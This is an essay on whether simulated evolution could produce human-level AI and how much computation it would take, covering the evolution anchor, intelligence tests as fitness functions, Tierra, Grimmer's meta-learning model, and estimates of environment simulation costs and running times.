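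Deadly surroundings reduce the value of learning, because a creature must survive long enough to use what it learns. If creatures have a 20 per cent chance of dying each day whatever they do, only 11 per cent of newborns live long enough to use a skill that takes ten days to learn. If the daily risk is 1 per cent, 90 per cent live that long. An engineer would therefore remove deaths that have nothing to do with a creature's behaviour. Weak selection for intelligence also has a cumulative effect, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, because each improvement spreads slowly and delays any later improvement that builds on it.

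Evolution can also get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes a design worse even though a very different design would be better. An engineer who noticed this could shift some of the search's effort from refining the current best design to exploring unusual ones. The engineer could also use a series of intelligence tests that gradually get harder, so that some small improvement always earns a higher score. Intermediate rewards need care, however, because they can also favour designs that never do the real task, like Layzell's makeshift radios.

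Finally, natural selection keeps producing mutations that have reliably killed earlier creatures, and it doesn't use the fact that different mutations can have similar effects. A program could record fatal mutations and avoid them. That would probably save little computation, because a creature that dies as an embryo has hardly used its brain, and the estimate counts only the computation done by brains. Learning from similarities between mutations could save much more, because the program could predict which changes to a genome would raise the score.

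Not all of these remedies require an artificial world. A programmer could also keep a record of bad mutations in a faithful copy of the Earth. Removing disease and hunger changes the world but not its physics, since a programmer can switch off infection in a simulated forest and still simulate every falling branch. The list is therefore a strong argument against copying nature's fitness function but a weaker one against copying its physics.

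### How much an engineer might save

For all Shulman and Bostrom know, the total saving could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

Their own figures make the largest of these savings, 25 orders of magnitude, hard to believe. They assume 10^25 neurons running for a billion years (about 3 × 10^16 seconds), or 3 × 10^41 neuron-seconds. Dividing by 10^25 leaves 3 × 10^16 neuron-seconds, enough to run one roughly human-sized brain of 10^11 neurons for less than four days. If it learned at anything like the human rate, the neuron-seconds would run out before anyone could tell whether it was intelligent. A saving of 10 orders of magnitude would leave enough to run 500 billion such brains for twenty years each, which seems much more like an evolutionary search. These results don't depend on how many operations it takes to simulate a neuron, although a search could do better if it found designs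 with far fewer neurons or much shorter childhoods.

Shulman and Bostrom also say that the argument from evolutionary algorithms may require cutting the computation by as many as thirty orders of magnitude. That would leave the equivalent of one human-sized brain running for three seconds. Better selection can't achieve a cut that large by itself, so simpler model neurons or faster computers would have to make up much of the difference.

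Ajeya Cotra gives two more reasons to expect engineers to beat natural selection. She thinks natural populations were probably far larger than a computational search needs, because their size depended on how many animals the habitat could support. She also thinks natural fitness is often a very noisy signal, and that artificial environments could test the desired behaviour much more cleanly.

Noise can greatly increase the number of lives needed to detect a useful mutation. Suppose a mutation raises an animal's chance of surviving to breed from 50 to 51 per cent. With about 20,000 animals that have the mutation and 20,000 that don't, the expected difference in survival is twice its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. If a cleaner test separated the two groups' average scores by one standard deviation, eight animals in each group would be enough. But Cotra's two savings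 overlap, because large populations help selection pick up weak signals. An engineer who reduced the population without making the test less noisy might lose many useful mutations.

Cotra did not lower the evolution anchor to account for these savings, partly to compensate for things she might have undercounted, such as the evolution of neurons' precursors.

### Selecting on tests of intelligence

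The most direct way to make selection less noisy is to use intelligence itself as the fitness function. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed this in 2008. He suggested starting with a simple intelligence in a simple body and a simple environment, then scaling all three up. If researchers could measure intelligence generally enough, they could breed from the creatures with the highest scores, and he expected progress to be far faster than in nature.

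For the measure, Legg drew on earlier work with Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took informal definitions of intelligence by various experts, extracted their common features and turned them into a formula. In outline, it is

intelligence = the sum, over all computable environments, of 2^(−K) × V

V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. An agent scores high by doing well across many environments, especially simple ones.

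Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no general procedure for finding the shortest program. A practical version would have to sample environments, perhaps by generating short programs at random. It would also need a limit on running time, because K measures only a program's length. A universe with short laws of physics counts as simple even if simulating it takes an astronomical amount of computation. With a time limit, the sample would include plenty of puzzles and games but no world simulated in anything close to microphysical detail.

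Cotra thinks that some abstract mathematical environments could take very little computation to run and still be rich enough to support extremely intelligent agents. Theorem proving makes this plausible, because a page of axioms generates both trivial problems and ones that have occupied mathematicians for centuries, and a program can usually check a formal proof with far less computation than it takes to find one. The moderate sceptic's complaint that worlds made of rules run out of things to discover is therefore unlikely to apply here. But most of the theorems that follow from a set of axioms are dull, so somebody still has to choose which ones the agents should try to prove.

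Cotra thinks it likely, though she is not confident, that environments of this kind would be enough to train a transformative model, meaning an AI system with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. A commenter on Sempere's post quotes her hedges and doubts that her claim is firm enough for the evolution anchor to serve as an upper bound. That seems fair, since she offers an informed guess and doesn't demonstrate it.

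### A world of competing programs

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the biologist Thomas Ray (1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer he built for short programs that copy themselves. The programs compete for processor time, which Ray compares to energy, and for memory, which he compares to space. Tierra has no physics, bodies, food or weather, and the programs face no tests.

Ray started with a single hand-written program of 80 instructions in a memory with room for 60,000. The program finds its beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves a block of memory, copies itself there one instruction at a time and sets the copy running. Each program gets a short turn on the processor, and the system introduces mutations by occasionally flipping a random bit. When the memory is about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper begins deleting programs, generally starting with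 the oldest but removing those that make many errors sooner. Programs that leave more copies become more common without any fitness function to score them.

Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions, which took Ray's laptop less than an hour to run. In one example, a single flipped bit makes a program miscalculate its length as 45 instructions. Its offspring lack the copying section, but they can reproduce by running the copying section of a complete program nearby. Programs of 79 instructions evolved that resisted these parasites, and then a parasite of 51 instructions evolved that evaded the resistance. Other programs, called hyper-parasites, used the parasites' processor time to copy themselves and drove the parasites extinct. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes creatures that exploit others for information or for energy.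 After the parasites died out, programs evolved that could reproduce only in groups, followed by cheats that exploited the groups.

Tierra is good evidence that a varied ecology doesn't need realistic physics, because the evolving programs themselves can provide most of the complexity. It is much weaker evidence about intelligence, since none of the programs did anything like reasoning. They also evolved the arms race between parasites and hosts that Shulman and Bostrom wanted to leave out.

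Ray's views also conflict with Legg's. Ray argued that simulations with predefined fitness functions are a dead end, because freely evolving creatures will find ways to exploit one another that no designer would have thought of. This may well be true, but a designer who wants intelligence in particular needs a reason to expect free evolution to produce it. Ray's own world needed careful design too. In ordinary machine code, almost any random change stops a program working, so he invented a language with only 32 instructions. He also let programs find code by matching patterns instead of giving exact addresses, an idea he took from how protein molecules recognise each other by shape.

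### Replacing the world with a chance of death

The philosopher Daniel Grimmer (2026), in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, reduces the environment to a series of tasks with a chance of death at each failure. He wants to model how the human mind evolved rather than build the most capable machine, but engineers could use the same method.

His example is a species of bird. During its childhood, each bird meets N predators and has to identify each one. It escapes if it identifies the predator correctly, and otherwise dies with probability ε. Survivors get one chance to breed, and Grimmer assumes they all have the same expected number of offspring. In the program, a neural network receives data representing what the bird sees and hears, and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The program doesn't simulate the birds or predators themselves.

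Let f₁ be the probability that the bird fails the first task, f₂ the probability that it fails the second, and so on. The bird dies at the first task only if it fails and the failure is fatal, which has probability εf₁, so it survives with probability 1 − εf₁. To reach adulthood it must survive every task. In the model, chance affects each guess separately, so the probabilities multiply, and the bird's fitness F is

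F = (1 − εf₁) × (1 − εf₂) × … × (1 − εf_N)

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, which gives

log F = log(1 − εf₁) + log(1 − εf₂) + … + log(1 − εf_N)

Log fitness is therefore the sum of the log probabilities of surviving each task. Suppose there are four tasks and a failure is fatal one time in ten. Two birds start out equally bad at the tasks and end up equally good, but one learns faster:

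| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Childhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner, chance of failing | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | |
| Chance of surviving | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.866 |
| Natural log of that chance | −0.0834 | −0.0202 | −0.0202 | −0.0202 | −0.1440 |
| Slow learner, chance of failing | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | |
| Chance of surviving | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.814 |
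| Natural log of that chance | −0.0834 | −0.0619 | −0.0408 | −0.0202 | −0.2063 |

The fast learner is about 6 per cent more likely to survive. If both kinds breed true, the ratio of fast to slow learners grows about three and a half times in twenty generations. A final exam on the fourth task alone would not distinguish them. The danger of death rewards learning here because the deaths result from the bird's own mistakes, whereas the random deaths considered earlier discouraged learning.

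The sum has the same form as the score in MAML++, a method for training networks to learn quickly. That score counts performance throughout learning, not just at the end. Grimmer also shows that, if mutations are small and reproduction is asexual, the average genome of a small population moves, with some random noise, in the direction that most increases log fitness. The average genome moves faster when the population has more genetic variation. Standard software for training neural networks can calculate the direction of movement, so a programmer can follow the average genome without simulating every bird. This is one way to exploit similarities between mutations, which natural selection does not do.

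The model leaves out a great deal, including sexual reproduction and the energy that learning uses. The overall layout of the brain is fixed, although Grimmer says that an extended version could let it evolve. The bird's actions don't affect which predators come next, and its guesses don't affect how its brain changes, so it can't learn by experiment. A failure kills the bird immediately or not at all, so the model doesn't select for storing food for the winter. Birds also can't breed after every task. If they could, early failures would do more damage because they would put more future offspring at risk, and a failure halfway through childhood would count only half as much as one at the start.

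Grimmer argues that general-purpose learning can evolve only if the tasks come from several different domains. In the example, one generation might have to spot alligators in murky water and the next brown snakes on red earth. If every generation met the same alligators, selection could build alligator recognition into the newborn brain, leaving less need to learn.

### Environments that a program generates

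In 2020 the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed having a program generate the environments. Grimmer summarizes the proposal as automating three things that researchers usually design by hand: the network's architecture, the way it learns and the environments in which it learns. Grimmer calls the last the most technically challenging and the least explored.

One way for a generator to select useful environments is to keep those that some creatures pass and others fail. If a proportion q of the population passes a test, the variance in the results is q(1 − q). This is largest, at 0.25, when half the creatures pass, and falls to about 0.01 when only one in a hundred passes. It is zero when all pass or all fail, so the test gives no basis for selection. As the creatures improve, the generator discards tests that have become too easy and adds harder ones. This would provide the smooth progression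 that Shulman and Bostrom recommend without anyone having to design it by hand.

Competition can have a similar effect, because opponents improve along with the creatures they compete against. A comment under Sempere's post cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The first version began by imitating human experts and then improved by playing against itself, and the next version skipped the imitation. Simulating Go takes almost no computation, but the game kept getting harder for the program because its opponent kept improving.

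The weakness of both methods is that a task can be difficult without requiring intelligence. A contest of reflexes or a test of memory for random digits, for example, could keep failing half the population indefinitely. A generator therefore also needs a standard for judging which difficult tasks are worth setting, and a person has to supply at least the first version of it.

### What the designers have to know

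The most serious practical objection to purpose-built environments is that researchers may not know how to build suitable ones. *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* presents a thought experiment in which researchers suddenly have 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future. If they wouldn't know what to apply these to in order to get much closer to general intelligence, computation isn't the only bottleneck. Cotra gave a probability of about 90 per cent that the computation in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough with 2020 algorithms, but her figure assumes that researchers already have suitable environments.

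One reply is that recognising intelligence is easier than designing it. Someone with no idea how to find a proof can still check one, and Ray did not have to know how a parasite would work before one evolved. This reply works well for abilities that a creature can show on its own, but it is less convincing for social ones. According to a comment on the same post, speaking is useful only if somebody understands, and there is nothing to understand until somebody speaks. A test for single creatures would not reward the first speaker. The designers could provide a scripted listener, but they would then have to decide in advance much of what there was to say.

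Another worry is that selecting for a narrow target will produce a narrow ability. Shulman and Bostrom themselves observe, in a discussion of animal intelligence, that chess programs beat people at chess but their algorithms don't easily adapt to other tasks. The natural remedy is to select on a wide variety of puzzles. A genome of 100 million letters holds at most 200 million bits, so it can't store separate answers to billions of different puzzles. A creature that solves most of them must have found something they have in common.

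They may still have fairly little in common. Grimmer notes that, by the "No Free Lunch" theorem, all learners perform equally well when averaged over all possible tasks. Intelligence is therefore general only relative to some range of tasks, which designers have to choose. General ability can extend well beyond the tasks that selected for it, since humans can do algebra and play chess although our ancestors' problems included neither. This counts against the sceptical argument that a realistic world settles the choice of tasks because it contains the kinds of problem our ancestors faced. Language models, trained mostly to predict text, may be the best current test of how far ability can extend beyond the tasks that produced it.

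The last objection is that designers put their own intelligence into the system through the tasks. It appears in World of Weird Things' *measuring a computer’s iq the singularity way* (2010), a blog post about Legg's tests. If programmers write a program to do well at Legg's games, using the strategies he counts as intelligent, is the program intelligent, or are the programmers? This is a fair question about hand-written strategies, but it is a weaker objection to an evolutionary search, where the designers write the problems and the search has to find the strategies.

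A carefully graded series of tests contains information about how to become intelligent, as well as about what counts as intelligence. A designer who puts counting before addition, and addition before algebra, saves the search a lot of trial and error. This helps someone who just wants an intelligent machine. Designing the tests would also take little computation, even counting the designers' own thinking. A thousand engineers thinking for ten years at 10^15 FLOP/s each would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, a negligible fraction of the evolution anchor.

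A purpose-built environment does weaken the argument from evolution, however. Shulman and Bostrom point out that anyone sufficiently optimistic about programmers' ability to find clever new tricks doesn't need that argument, because programmers could then solve even problems that were extremely hard for blind evolution. Similarly, the more a purpose-built environment relies on clever design, the less support it gets from evolution's success. If good design reduced the computation by ten orders of magnitude, success would depend mostly on the designers, and the fact that evolution once produced intelligence without them would be little evidence that they could do it.

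## What each kind of environment would cost in computation

The evolution anchor, which counts only the computation done by animal brains, is the usual starting point for estimating what simulated evolution would cost. To calculate it, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, started with the time since the first neurons appeared, about 600 million years or roughly 10^16 seconds. (TAI stands for transformative AI.) She took the nematode, a tiny worm, as the typical animal. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive at any time. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons, so she allowed each worm 10^4 FLOP/s. This gives

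10^16 seconds × 10^21 creatures × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

Counting human brains as well as worms would hardly change the estimate. Seven billion human brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10^24 operations per second, compared with 10^25 for the worms, and there have been billions of people for only about two centuries. Cotra regarded the estimate as very rough. To get from the anchor to the computation that researchers would need, she used a distribution with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, skewed towards smaller amounts.

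Sempere objected that a program can't compute what neurons do without also computing what stimulates them. Even a program that plays Go has to keep track of the board. One of his reviewers, Alexey Guzey, agreed that counting only the neurons saves orders of magnitude, but pointed out that nobody knows in advance which neurons will fire. Another, Misha Yagudin, suggested judging the omission by how much computation the environment needs compared with the brains. An extra 10 per cent would be within the model's precision, an equal amount would be concerning, ten times as much would make the anchor a mistake, and 10^10 times as much would be a disaster.

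Cotra noted that text, images and video take almost no computation to supply. She also thought that brains would probably need most of the computation even in a rich simulated world, because game-playing programs and the games they played needed roughly similar amounts. That comparison is reasonable for the large neural networks that play video games, but it doesn't apply to worms. Sempere's figure for the video game Minecraft is about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, which is fifty million times what Cotra allowed for a nematode worm's brain.

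A commenter on Sempere's post suggested that training data can serve as a complex environment and takes almost no computation to provide. This works for some abilities, but recorded data doesn't respond to what a creature does. If a creature can take any of ten actions at each step, covering every sequence of twenty steps would require 10^20 recordings. A simulation only has to calculate the consequences of the actions the creature actually takes.

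### Estimates from one game world to every atom

The totals for simulating an environment differ by more than thirty orders of magnitude. The highest comes from Meandering Moose's post, *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*. The table compares each total with the computation used to train the language model Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation used in AI. The two rows about energy estimate how much computation life on Earth could have done, rather than how much a simulation would need.

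| What the estimate covers | Calculation | Total (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4's training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brains only (Cotra) | 10^16 s × 10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s | 10^41 | 2 × 10^14 | No environment |
| One Minecraft-class world (Sempere's figure) | 10^16 s × 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^27 | 10 | Far too small for all the creatures |
| The Earth's atmosphere (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 10^16 s × 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s | 4 × 10^29 | 800 | Assumes that the model runs no faster than real weather; no ground or life |
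| A graphics card for every 10-metre square of the Earth (a commenter on Sempere's post) | 10^16 s × 5 × 10^12 squares × 10^12 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^40 | 10^14 | 200 million worms share each card |
| A Minecraft-class world for every worm | 10^16 s × 10^21 worlds × 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^48 | 10^22 | No sharing at all |
| The Earth's energy supply (Erdil) | 10^9 years × 10^36 FLOP per year | 10^45 | 2 × 10^18 | Rough reductions spanning three orders of magnitude |
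| The same energy at the human body's efficiency (Ahuja and Schmidt) | Energy × operations per joule, with further reductions | 2 × 10^40 | 4 × 10^13 | Too low to be an upper bound |
| Atoms of living things and their surroundings (Meandering Moose) | 10^16 s × 10^44 atoms × 1 FLOP/s | 10^60 | 2 × 10^33 | An atom needs far more than one operation per second |

The Minecraft figure is the combined peak speed of the processor and graphics card that one website recommends for the game. Nobody measured how many operations the game performs, so the true figure is probably lower.

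The atmosphere figure needs a larger correction. Ahuja and Schmidt multiplied the peak speed of the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer, by the length of evolutionary history. They acknowledged that this overstates the total, because a computer can simulate a billion years in less than a billion years. By their own figures, the model needed about 4 × 10^16 operations to simulate a day of weather, or 5 × 10^11 for each simulated second. Over 10^16 seconds that comes to 5 × 10^27 FLOP, about a hundredth of the total in the table.

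So simulating the air over the whole planet takes about as much computation as one Minecraft-class world, because a weather model calculates only average winds and temperatures over areas typically kilometres across. It can determine whether a creature gets rained on, but not whether a branch will bear the creature's weight. Sempere also mentions a newer weather computer that cost £1.2 billion and performs 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Running it continuously for 10^16 seconds would take 6 × 10^32 FLOP, still less than a hundred-millionth of the evolution anchor.

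A simulated world also needs things that creatures can touch. The commenter who proposed the graphics cards divided the Earth's surface, 5 × 10^14 square metres, into squares of 10 metres by 10 metres and gave each square one card, running at 10^12 FLOP/s, to handle its physics. Together the cards would perform 5 × 10^24 FLOP/s, half as much as the worms' brains. The commenter called this a rounding error. An extra 50 per cent is more than a rounding error on Yagudin's scale, but it is tiny compared with the uncertainty about the brains.

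The commenter also suggested using a smaller planet with more habitable land, and concentrating the computing power where the creatures are. Sempere replied that it would be awkward to simulate things crossing from one square to another, and wondered whether the world could be a series of closed rooms instead. He accepted neglecting empty areas but worried about consistency. If a beaver dams a stream and leaves, the program must either keep simulating the stream or store enough information to work out what the valley looks like when the beaver comes back. Storing the information replaces some computation with memory, and none of the totals in the table include memory.

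### How sharing changes the total

The earlier formula for total computation, N × T × (a + e/k), helps explain the gap between a game world for every worm and a graphics card for every square. With Cotra's 10^21 worms living for 10^16 seconds, N × T is 10^37 creature-seconds, and a, the computation for each brain, is 10^4 FLOP/s.

If every worm has its own Minecraft-class world, then e is 5 × 10^11 and k is 1:

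10^37 × (10^4 + 5 × 10^11) ≈ 5 × 10^48 FLOP

With the squares, e is 10^12. Spreading 10^21 worms over 5 × 10^12 squares puts 2 × 10^8 in each, so e/k is 5,000:

10^37 × (10^4 + 5,000) = 1.5 × 10^41 FLOP

The environment accounts for 5 × 10^40 of this. Sharing has reduced its computation by eight orders of magnitude, although each graphics card is twice as powerful as the game's hardware.

But 5,000 operations per second is very little for simulating a worm's surroundings. It may be enough to calculate how much food is nearby and whether a predator has found the worm, but not to track how each grain of soil moves as the worm pushes past. The estimate therefore works only if worms don't need detailed physics. That seems likely, since nematodes aren't expected to invent tools, but it is still an assumption about which details affect selection. The commenter made this assumption openly, saying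 that the worms probably don't matter much and that one graphics card per human-sized creature would be a better comparison.

Realism adds proportionally much less computation when brains are larger. Suppose someone repeated only the last ten million years of evolution, with ten million creatures alive at a time, each with a brain as demanding as a human's, at 10^15 FLOP/s. N × T would be about 3 × 10^21 creature-seconds, so the brains would take 3 × 10^36 FLOP. Giving every creature its own graphics card running at 10^12 FLOP/s would add 3 × 10^33 FLOP, or 0.1%.

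This search would have to start with something like an ape's brain, which took evolution nearly all of the previous 600 million years to produce. Still, the example suggests that the program could sensibly save computation by giving early creatures a crude world and adding detail as their brains grew large enough to use it.

### The cost of simulating molecules

The argument for counting molecules is that evolution works by changing DNA. Meandering Moose's post contrasts this with a child's learning, where brain activity improves the brain, so counting only that activity makes sense. In evolution, a neuron's activity matters only through its effect on the animal's fitness, and the same is true of the heart, the gut and the world outside.

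This is a fair description of natural selection, but simple rules could replace much of the detail, as in the earlier example of disease.

The post multiplies 10^28 atoms per person by 10^10 people, and then by a million to cover other life and the environment. The product is 10^44 atoms. At one operation per atom per second for 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^60 FLOP. The post prints 10^40 atoms and 10^70 operations, which must be slips, since its inputs don't give either number. Ahuja and Schmidt call the factor of a million arbitrary. It is also much too small for a copy of the whole planet, which contains about 10^50 atoms.

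One operation per atom per second is also far too low, as the post acknowledges. Programs that simulate individual atoms usually advance them one or two femtoseconds at a time, because chemical bonds vibrate so quickly. A femtosecond is 10^-15 seconds. If each step takes a hundred operations per atom, a low estimate, then each simulated second takes about 10^17 operations per atom. The total for 10^44 atoms then rises from 10^60 to 10^77 FLOP.

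Biologists who simulate cells face this problem. *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* notes that simulations at molecular resolution cover only short periods of a cell's cycle. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a model of a very simple bacterium in which each particle stands for several atoms. Even so, its builders made the cell half its normal diameter, and so about an eighth of its normal volume, to keep the computation manageable.

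Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulated a complete cycle of growth and division in the same kind of bacterium, JCVI-syn3A, which has only about 500 genes. Their model combines several methods to follow the positions of the cell's components and the rates of its chemical reactions, without tracking every atom. University of Illinois' *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* reports that fifty simulations used 15,000 graphics-processor hours, or 300 hours each. University of Illinois' *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* gives a similar figure: two processors took six days, or 288 processor-hours in total, to simulate a 105-minute cycle.

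Simulating one of the simplest bacteria took about 170 seconds of processor time for each simulated second. If a processor performs 10^13 FLOP/s, that is up to 2 × 10^15 FLOP per simulated second, twice Cotra's estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for a human brain.

Simulating all of the world's microbes with this model, about 5 × 10^30 of them, would take roughly 10^62 FLOP over 10^16 seconds. The nematodes would need less because there are fewer of them. A nematode has about a thousand cells, so even if each cell were as simple as JCVI-syn3A, simulating its body would take 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Simulating all nematodes over evolutionary history would take 2 × 10^55 FLOP. Cotra acknowledged that, for early animals with very few neurons, appropriately simulating their DNA might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems.

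A less detailed model can require far less computation. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* describes an earlier simulation of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with 525 genes. Its programmers split the cell's machinery into 28 modules, such as metabolism and DNA repair, and solved each one separately in steps of one second. A cluster of 128 processor cores took ten hours to simulate one division, about as long as the real cell takes to divide. If each core performs 10^10 FLOP/s, the simulation needed at most about 10^12 FLOP per simulated second. The computation needed for these two models therefore differs about a thousandfold, even though the bacteria have similar numbers of genes.

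### Why an energy budget does not limit the cost

Ege Erdil tried to avoid choosing a level of detail by asking how much computation the Earth's energy could have supported. The calculation uses Landauer's principle, a result in physics which says that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

minimum energy per bit = k_B × temperature × ln 2

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At 3 kelvin, about the temperature of deep space, the minimum energy per erasure is 3 × 10^-23 joules. Ahuja and Schmidt put the Earth's energy budget at 4 × 10^24 joules per year, enough for about 10^47 erasures.

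Erdil then reduced the estimate in several steps. The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, which raises the minimum energy a hundredfold. Each floating-point operation probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures. Real systems use 10^4 to 10^5 times the minimum energy, and only between a hundredth and a thousandth of the Earth's energy goes into evolution. Erdil settled on 10^36 FLOP per year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The billion-year total would be 10^46 with the smallest value for every reduction and 10^43 with the largest.

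Ahuja and Schmidt sought a tighter bound by replacing Landauer's minimum with the number of operations a human performs per joule, reasoning that people turn energy into computation more efficiently than the Earth as a whole does. This gave about 2 × 10^40 FLOP when they used the energy consumed by the whole body, and 6 × 10^40 when they used the energy consumed by the brain alone. They recommended the smaller figure as the new upper bound.

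That figure is too low to be an upper bound. A person who uses about 100 watts and has a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 10^13 FLOP per joule. Multiplying this by the energy that the Earth receives in a billion years gives 4 × 10^46 FLOP, two million times the published figure. The difference presumably comes from reductions in the spreadsheet that the text doesn't explain, but they go too far. Spread over a billion years, 2 × 10^40 FLOP averages 6 × 10^23 FLOP/s, less than a tenth of what Cotra attributes to the brains of people alive today. People use only a tiny part of the energy the Earth receives, at the efficiency the method assumes, so a limit based on all of that energy has to be higher than what their brains perform.

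The energy bound, even if correct, limits how much information processing could have taken place in brains and other natural systems, not how much computation it would take to simulate the Earth. A simulation has to calculate the results of processes that involve no computing. A stone rolls downhill without anything working out its path, but a computer must perform operations, and use energy, to predict where it will stop. Ahuja and Schmidt note that simulating a process may take more energy than the process itself, so a simulated Earth could need more energy than the real one receives.

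A real bacterium runs on less than a trillionth of a watt. If a graphics processor uses 300 watts, the simulation's 170 seconds of processor time take about 50,000 joules, at least 10^16 times as much energy as the real cell uses.

### Running time

How long a simulation would take depends on the hardware as well as the FLOP total. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon and Anthropic use for AI, has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, it would need more than four trillion years to perform the 10^41 operations in the evolution anchor. It could perform the 5 × 10^27 operations for a single Minecraft-class world in less than three months if the chips could divide the work perfectly.

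Larger computers will narrow the gap. Some companies don't disclose their training computation, but Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates that the largest models of 2026 took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, training runs would reach 10^41 FLOP in another twenty years. Nesov expects slower growth, to 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028 and 2.2 × 10^29 in 2031. If growth continued at the 2028-2031 rate, training runs would reach 10^41 FLOP in the mid-2060s. Both extrapolations assume that funding and supplies of chips and electricity grow fast enough.

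The other problem is that events in a simulated world have to happen in order, and more chips won't change that. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* gives economic reasons not to train a model for more than about nine months. Fitting 10^16 seconds of evolution into nine months means running the world 400 million times faster than real time. If its creatures affect one another every simulated millisecond, the computer has 2.4 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to calculate each millisecond and pass on the results. Light travels less than a millimetre in that time, so a signal could not cross a large chip. For comparison, Thornburg and colleagues' simulated bacterium grew about 80 times more slowly than a real one.

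The practical remedy is to simulate less history. Ahuja and Schmidt consider skipping periods when little that mattered to intelligence was happening, although they don't know how to identify those periods reliably. If a thousandth of the history were enough, the computer would have 2.4 nanoseconds for each simulated millisecond, which is only a few processor clock cycles. Separate populations could evolve in parallel on different machines, but that doesn't help when a later adaptation depends on an earlier one.

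In response to Sempere's objection, the commenter who proposed the graphics cards said that running time didn't matter for a thought experiment about whether a given amount of computation would be enough. That was right, but so was Sempere's answer that the amount of computation would then no longer predict when anyone could build such an AI.

### Whether evolution still gives an upper bound

People often use the evolution anchor to argue that human-level AI can't require more than a certain amount of computation. The reasoning is simple:

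1. Evolution produced human intelligence using about 10^41 FLOP.
2. People can design a search that is at least as efficient as evolution.
3. So 10^41 FLOP is enough to produce human-level intelligence.

Sempere had found this argument persuasive because it seemed to depend on what evolution had done, not on guesses about future algorithms. His objection undermines the first premise, because the 10^41 FLOP estimate covers only brains, and evolution also used a planet. If a search needs a detailed copy of the planet, the amount of computation certain to be enough could be 10^60 FLOP or far more, which is too high to be useful in practice.

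He thought the objection should change most people's forecasts only slightly, by between 0.1 and 10 per cent. The anchor has a weight of only 10 per cent in Cotra's overall forecast. The commenter who proposed the graphics cards had never treated the anchor as more than a loose upper bound, and said that adding six orders of magnitude would barely affect the conclusion. Another commenter replied that some people rely on it more heavily, including in well-known arguments that advanced AI is likely this century. For them, an increase of several orders of magnitude matters because it could delay the predicted date by decades.

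Cotra did not treat the anchor as a strict upper limit. She gave a 10 per cent chance that more computation would be necessary, and said that 25 per cent would be defensible but she couldn't see how to defend 50. One of her reasons was that AI had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with vastly less computation than evolution had used. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. By her estimate, the animals of the past together performed that much computation in less than a second.

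At 10^25 FLOP/s, fifty seconds of evolution would take as much computation as training Grok 4, and about two minutes would match Nesov's figure for the largest models of 2026. These models are obviously far more capable than jellyfish, though they would be no more capable than the first animals with neurons if computation alone determined ability. However, Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that none of the six leading models it tested on its own staff's work had met the standard it expects of an employee.

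A commenter on Erdil's post, *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, concluded from the success of deep learning that the anchor is too improbable to deserve further attention. Erdil replied that an upper bound isn't a prediction, and that a decade of progress did not rule out a requirement of around 10^40 FLOP. Erdil is right that a bound can be true and still far above the real requirement, but a bound that far above current practice gives forecasters little guidance. Language models also learn from human writing, so they benefit from intelligence that evolution had already produced. Their success shows that training on human writing needs much less computation than evolution did, but it is weaker evidence of how much computation it would take to evolve intelligence from scratch.

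So 10^41 FLOP is a plausible upper estimate, but evolution's success doesn't prove that it is enough. Relying on this figure means assuming that an environment would work even if it took no more computation to simulate than the brains. The graphics-card calculation makes that assumption believable, and a purpose-built environment might need much less.

### A correction for the Earth's luck

The upper bound may also be too low if the evolution of intelligence needed luck, which our own existence can't rule out. Repeating the computation done on Earth might then fail, no matter how accurate the environment is. Erdil therefore considered multiplying the bound by the number of attempts needed to succeed.

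Erdil's estimate uses a model by the economist Robin Hanson, which assumes that intelligent life requires several "hard steps", each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are n steps, the probability of completing them all in time t is proportional to t^n, as long as t is short compared with the time each step would usually take. Doubling the time then multiplies the chance of success by 2^n.

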